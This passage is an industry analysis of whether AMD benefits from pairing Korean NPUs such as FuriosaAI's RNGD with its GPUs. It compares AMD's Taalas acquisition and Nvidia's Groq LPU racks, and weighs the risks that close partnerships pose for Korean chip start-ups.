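AMD gains from offering an NPU in place of some of its GPUs only if it wins enough extra business. Suppose AMD would earn 30% less from a mixed system than from one with only its own accelerators. To break even, its chance of winning the contract with the mixed system would have to be about 1.43 times as high (1/0.7), for example about 29% instead of 20%.

That is plausible for a challenger. A market leader that already had an 80% chance would need 114%, which is impossible. Nvidia therefore has much less reason than AMD to help sell an independent company's accelerator. It can still profit from a specialized chip of its own, because it keeps all the revenue.

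AMD could gain extra business in three ways: by selling more CPUs, by giving buyers more choice, or by winning government customers.

The evidence is strongest for CPUs. Su told analysts in the call that Kovar covered that OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC processors to run the servers for its first custom accelerators. AMD still sells OpenAI a CPU for each server, even if the accelerators do work that AMD's GPUs would otherwise do. But AMD did not have to help sell the accelerators to get that business, and any server maker can already put an EPYC processor in a machine with a Korean NPU.

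The extra CPU sales in South Korea would also be small. FuriosaAI expected 20,000 RNGD chips in 2026, enough for 2,500 servers with eight cards each. If every server had two EPYC processors at $10,000 apiece, AMD would take in $50 million, or 0.6% of its data-center revenue for one quarter. AMD can accept NPUs because it can still sell CPUs for the servers that use them, but a few thousand Korean servers would hardly justify much engineering work.

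Some evidence suggests that a wider choice of chips attracts buyers. Su said in July that no single type of chip suits every job, although she expected GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models, 권 reported. AMD's partnership with Cerebras, which makes a competing accelerator, has already led to GPU sales. Cerebras planned to install Helios racks in its own data centers, according to AMD (2026).

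FuriosaAI is unlikely to become a customer of that kind, because it sells cards and servers and does not run large data centers. MangoBoost could, since it is already filling its Gangnam facility with AMD GPUs. But MangoBoost was buying those GPUs before FuriosaAI joined the project, so the purchases are not evidence that a Korean NPU helps AMD sell GPUs.

The evidence for government sales is the weakest. AMD has also promised to spend up to £2 billion in the United Kingdom on AI research and innovation, and describes the plans as aligned with the British government's strategies for AI and AI hardware. So AMD seeks good relations with governments by supporting national programs. In both countries, though, the announced commitments are AMD's own, not government orders for its chips. AMD could benefit if South Korea's government later required new data centers to include Korean NPUs, because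 it would have a tested system to offer, but the government has not announced such a rule.

### AMD buys an inference chip of its own

AMD partnered with Cerebras seven months after Nvidia's deal with Groq. *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) contrasted Nvidia, which had paid for a second kind of inference chip, with AMD, which had found a partner that made one. About a week later, on 6 August, AMD also agreed to buy an inference chip designer, the Toronto start-up Taalas.

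AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to include Taalas's technology in its future accelerators and build systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. The technology would then do much the same job alongside AMD's GPUs as the Korean NPUs.

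Taalas builds a trained model directly into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to keep fetching the weights from separate memory. That fetching usually limits decode speed. Taalas says its chips can generate answers thousands of times as fast as existing GPUs. Its first chip runs a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the company was working on chips for larger models when AMD agreed to buy it. Larger models are harder because the number of circuits needed grows with the number of weights.

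Each Taalas chip works with only one model, so an operator that wants a new model has to order new chips. A company with RNGD cards can load a new one as soon as the software supports it. Taalas might suit a service that expects to answer billions of requests with the same model, but a Korean NPU would be safer for a company that changes models every few months or runs several at once.

AMD signed the agreement with FuriosaAI and MangoBoost on 4 November, when the Taalas purchase was nearly complete, so it evidently thought it had room for both. But the purchase weakens the Korean companies' bargaining position, because AMD keeps all the profit on a chip it owns and decides when the next version comes out. If Taalas succeeds with larger models, AMD's sales staff will have less reason to recommend RNGD.

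### Nvidia's GPU and LPU system

Nvidia reached a deal with Groq in December 2025. Groq called it a non-exclusive license, while 권 describes it as a purchase of Groq's assets for about $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia.

Nvidia's inference chip from the deal, the Groq 3 LPU, keeps the weights in SRAM. Nvidia sells it in racks of 256, called LPX, to work alongside its Vera Rubin GPU racks. One LPX rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM and can read it at about 40,000 terabytes a second. An AMD MI455X has more than three times as much memory but would take over 1,700 times as long to read the same amount of data. The largest models do not fit in a single LPX rack, so the GPUs hold the users' KV caches and handle attention, while the LPUs do much of the remaining work on each token.

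Nvidia claims that adding LPX racks can increase output per megawatt by up to 35 times for models with a trillion weights. The gain depends on how fast the system answers each user. Suppose a group of GPUs can serve 1,000 users at 50 tokens a second each, but only 10 users at 500. A system that serves 350 users at 500 tokens a second with the same power has a 35-fold advantage at that speed, even if it has none at 50. Gains this large therefore apply to customers who pay for very fast answers, such as programmers with AI agents that write code.

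Nvidia's claim cannot be compared with AMD and Cerebras's fivefold gain, because Nvidia used GPUs as its baseline, while AMD and Cerebras used Cerebras's chips alone. AMD based its original figure on a simulation of the system running Kimi 2.6, a Chinese AI model with a trillion weights.

Nvidia's LPU and FuriosaAI's RNGD also serve different buyers. An LPX rack makes very large models answer extremely quickly, while RNGD is a low-power card for ordinary air-cooled servers. A hospital or a web portal may not need 500 tokens a second. Nvidia's system still makes it harder for Korean NPU designers to argue that GPU companies need them, since both Nvidia and AMD now own a specialized inference chip. Samsung, however, benefits from the LPU because its foundry makes the chip.

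### Nvidia in South Korea

Nvidia announced its largest Korean plan in October 2025, during the APEC summit in South Korea. It said that more than 260,000 of its GPUs would go to the country. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each get up to 50,000, and the internet company Naver would get 60,000.

Nvidia's planned GPUs would need roughly half a gigawatt, at about 2 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Their number is about 3,600 times the 72 GPUs in the single Helios rack that AMD may place in South Korea in 2027. Nvidia's plan will take years to carry out, so its total is a poor guide to how many GPUs the customers have installed so far.

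In 2025, however, the science ministry used a supplementary budget of about 1.5 trillion won to obtain some 13,000 Nvidia GPUs through Korean cloud companies. The same ministry signed the MOU with AMD in July 2026 and argues against relying on one foreign supplier. It has good reason to do both, because researchers immediately needed GPUs that work with existing software, and a mixed system with Korean NPUs will take years to develop. But buying Nvidia GPUs also gives Korean programmers more reason to learn CUDA instead of ROCm or an NPU's software.

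Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, visited South Korea in June 2026. 권 partly attributes Huang's and Su's visits to the memory shortage. Nvidia has much more to offer a supplier than AMD. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The new total equals more than seven years of AMD's revenue at the current rate, though it covers more than memory and Nvidia did not say how much of it involves Korean suppliers.

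권 and 황 write that SK hynix sells a large share of its HBM to Nvidia, whereas Samsung is trying to sell HBM and manufacturing services to several companies, including AMD. AMD is therefore more important to Samsung's plans than its size would suggest. Neither memory maker has to choose between AMD and Nvidia, and in a shortage both memory makers can sell everything they make.

Nvidia is also competing for partners in robotics, another subject of AMD's July MOU. Madison Huang, Jensen Huang's daughter and a marketing director for Nvidia's robotics and simulation products, was due to visit in November. 권 expected her to discuss physical AI with Samsung, SK Group and LG Electronics. These companies own factories and make machines, so they can use robots themselves. AMD's announced robotics project, a research competition, is a much smaller start.

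Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and director in November and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Huang had dealt personally with the heads of Korea's largest companies for years, so his successor may have to rebuild some of those relationships. Nvidia's memory orders and its customers' GPU plans do not depend on Huang in the same way. Kress said the company's product plans were on track.

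### Rebellions

Rebellions, one of South Korea's best-known NPU designers, has had contact with both AMD and Nvidia. Park Sung-hyun and several colleagues founded it in 2020, and in 2024 it merged with Sapeon, a chip company backed by SK Telecom. Samsung makes its chips. Rebellions' first data-center product, ATOM, is a fairly small inference chip with graphics memory.

Its newer REBEL-Quad is closer to a large GPU. It joins four processor dies in one package with 144 gigabytes of HBM3E, which delivers 4.8 terabytes a second. Its memory capacity and bandwidth are three times RNGD's and about the same as those of Nvidia's H200. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each fits on one REBEL-Quad, leaving about half the memory for KV caches, while RNGD needs at least two cards. Using one card also avoids the delays of exchanging results between cards over PCIe. REBEL-Quad could therefore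 do more of the work in a mixed system than RNGD, but it is also more likely to replace an AMD GPU outright.

Rebellions took part in the ministry's meeting with AMD Korea on 20 August, according to 서. The same month, Park met Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in the United States. 권 and 황 write that they discussed ways to cooperate, but 권 notes that the companies disclosed no details.

Rebellions missed Su's October roundtable because Park and other senior executives were traveling abroad, 권 and 황 reported. The organizers had also moved the event forward by a day at short notice. No one has reported that Rebellions decided to work with Nvidia instead of AMD, and a scheduling conflict is enough to explain its absence.

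Missing the roundtable probably did Rebellions little harm, because the July MOU covers Korean NPUs in general and the companies that attended left without contracts. FuriosaAI now has an advantage as the only NPU company in the Seoul test cluster. It will be the first to learn how AMD's software passes work to another chip, and the partners may design the system around its needs. Rebellions could still join later, particularly if the ministry wants the design to work with several Korean chips.

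Rebellions also has no obvious reason to choose between AMD and Nvidia. Its chips do only inference, so many of its potential customers will own GPUs from one or both companies. Working with Nvidia would give it access to more of those customers, but AMD may be easier to deal with because, as the challenger, it has more to gain from a partner's chip. Talking to both would also help Rebellions negotiate with each.

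### FuriosaAI's case for several suppliers

At the August meeting, Kim Han-joon of FuriosaAI argued for buying accelerators from several vendors. 서 described FuriosaAI as joining an "anti-Nvidia camp". That goes further than Kim's argument, since Nvidia could be one of those vendors. FuriosaAI would also lose sales if it refused to work in data centers that use Nvidia's GPUs.

A second supplier can save a company money even if its product is worse. Suppose a company needs 1,000 servers and buys 100 of them from a new supplier. If this persuades the main supplier to cut its price by 5% on the other 900, the company saves the price of 45 servers. It would still save money overall if the new supplier's servers cost less than 45% more for the same work, before counting any extra engineering.

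Kim's examples, OpenAI and Anthropic, can afford engineers for each type of chip. A Korean bank or university would need a cloud company to provide the mixed system as a finished service. The examples are therefore good evidence that Kim's argument holds for the largest buyers, but weak evidence that it holds for others.

The argument also helps AMD more than FuriosaAI. A buyer that wants bargaining power with Nvidia can get most of it by adding AMD, whose GPUs handle both training and inference. FuriosaAI would be a third supplier, and its NPUs would handle only part of that work. Since the buyer already has an alternative to Nvidia, FuriosaAI needs a clear advantage in cost or power use to win the order.

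### Risks for the Korean companies

A Korean company that works closely with AMD ties some of its engineering to AMD's schedule. AMD can change how its GPUs store a KV cache, end software support for an older GPU, or launch a new GPU that removes the NPU's advantage. The MI455X has probably already overtaken RNGD in memory bandwidth per watt. A partner that learns about such changes early can plan its next chip around them, but the July MOU does not guarantee Korean designers access to AMD's unreleased products.

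The companies can reduce this risk by doing as much of the work as possible in shared software. If FuriosaAI improves how vLLM passes a request between different chips, for example, it can use much of that work with Nvidia's GPUs too. Work on AMD's own transfer software would be less useful elsewhere. The companies therefore have a practical interest in open standards, which make it easier to change partners.

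A successful test may also bring no orders. The Korean companies' engineers would still have spent months on it, time a start-up could have used to adapt models for paying customers. Suppose FuriosaAI assigned ten engineers to the Seoul cluster for six months. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost $750,000. At a profit of $3,000 per card, FuriosaAI would have to sell 250 more cards to recover the money, enough to fill a little over six racks.

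That target is modest for FuriosaAI, which expects 20,000 chips in a year, so the test is a reasonable gamble. It would be harder to justify for a smaller company with no chip in mass production. The ministry or a cloud company could improve the odds by promising to buy a set number of systems if the test meets an agreed target for cost, speed and power.

A close partnership could also end in a takeover. Within a year, Nvidia hired away the leaders of Groq and AMD bought Taalas, both of which designed inference chips. FuriosaAI reportedly rejected an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025. Its investors might welcome a higher offer from AMD, but an American company would then own what the government had funded as a Korean alternative to foreign chips. Neither AMD nor FuriosaAI has suggested that it is considering such a deal.
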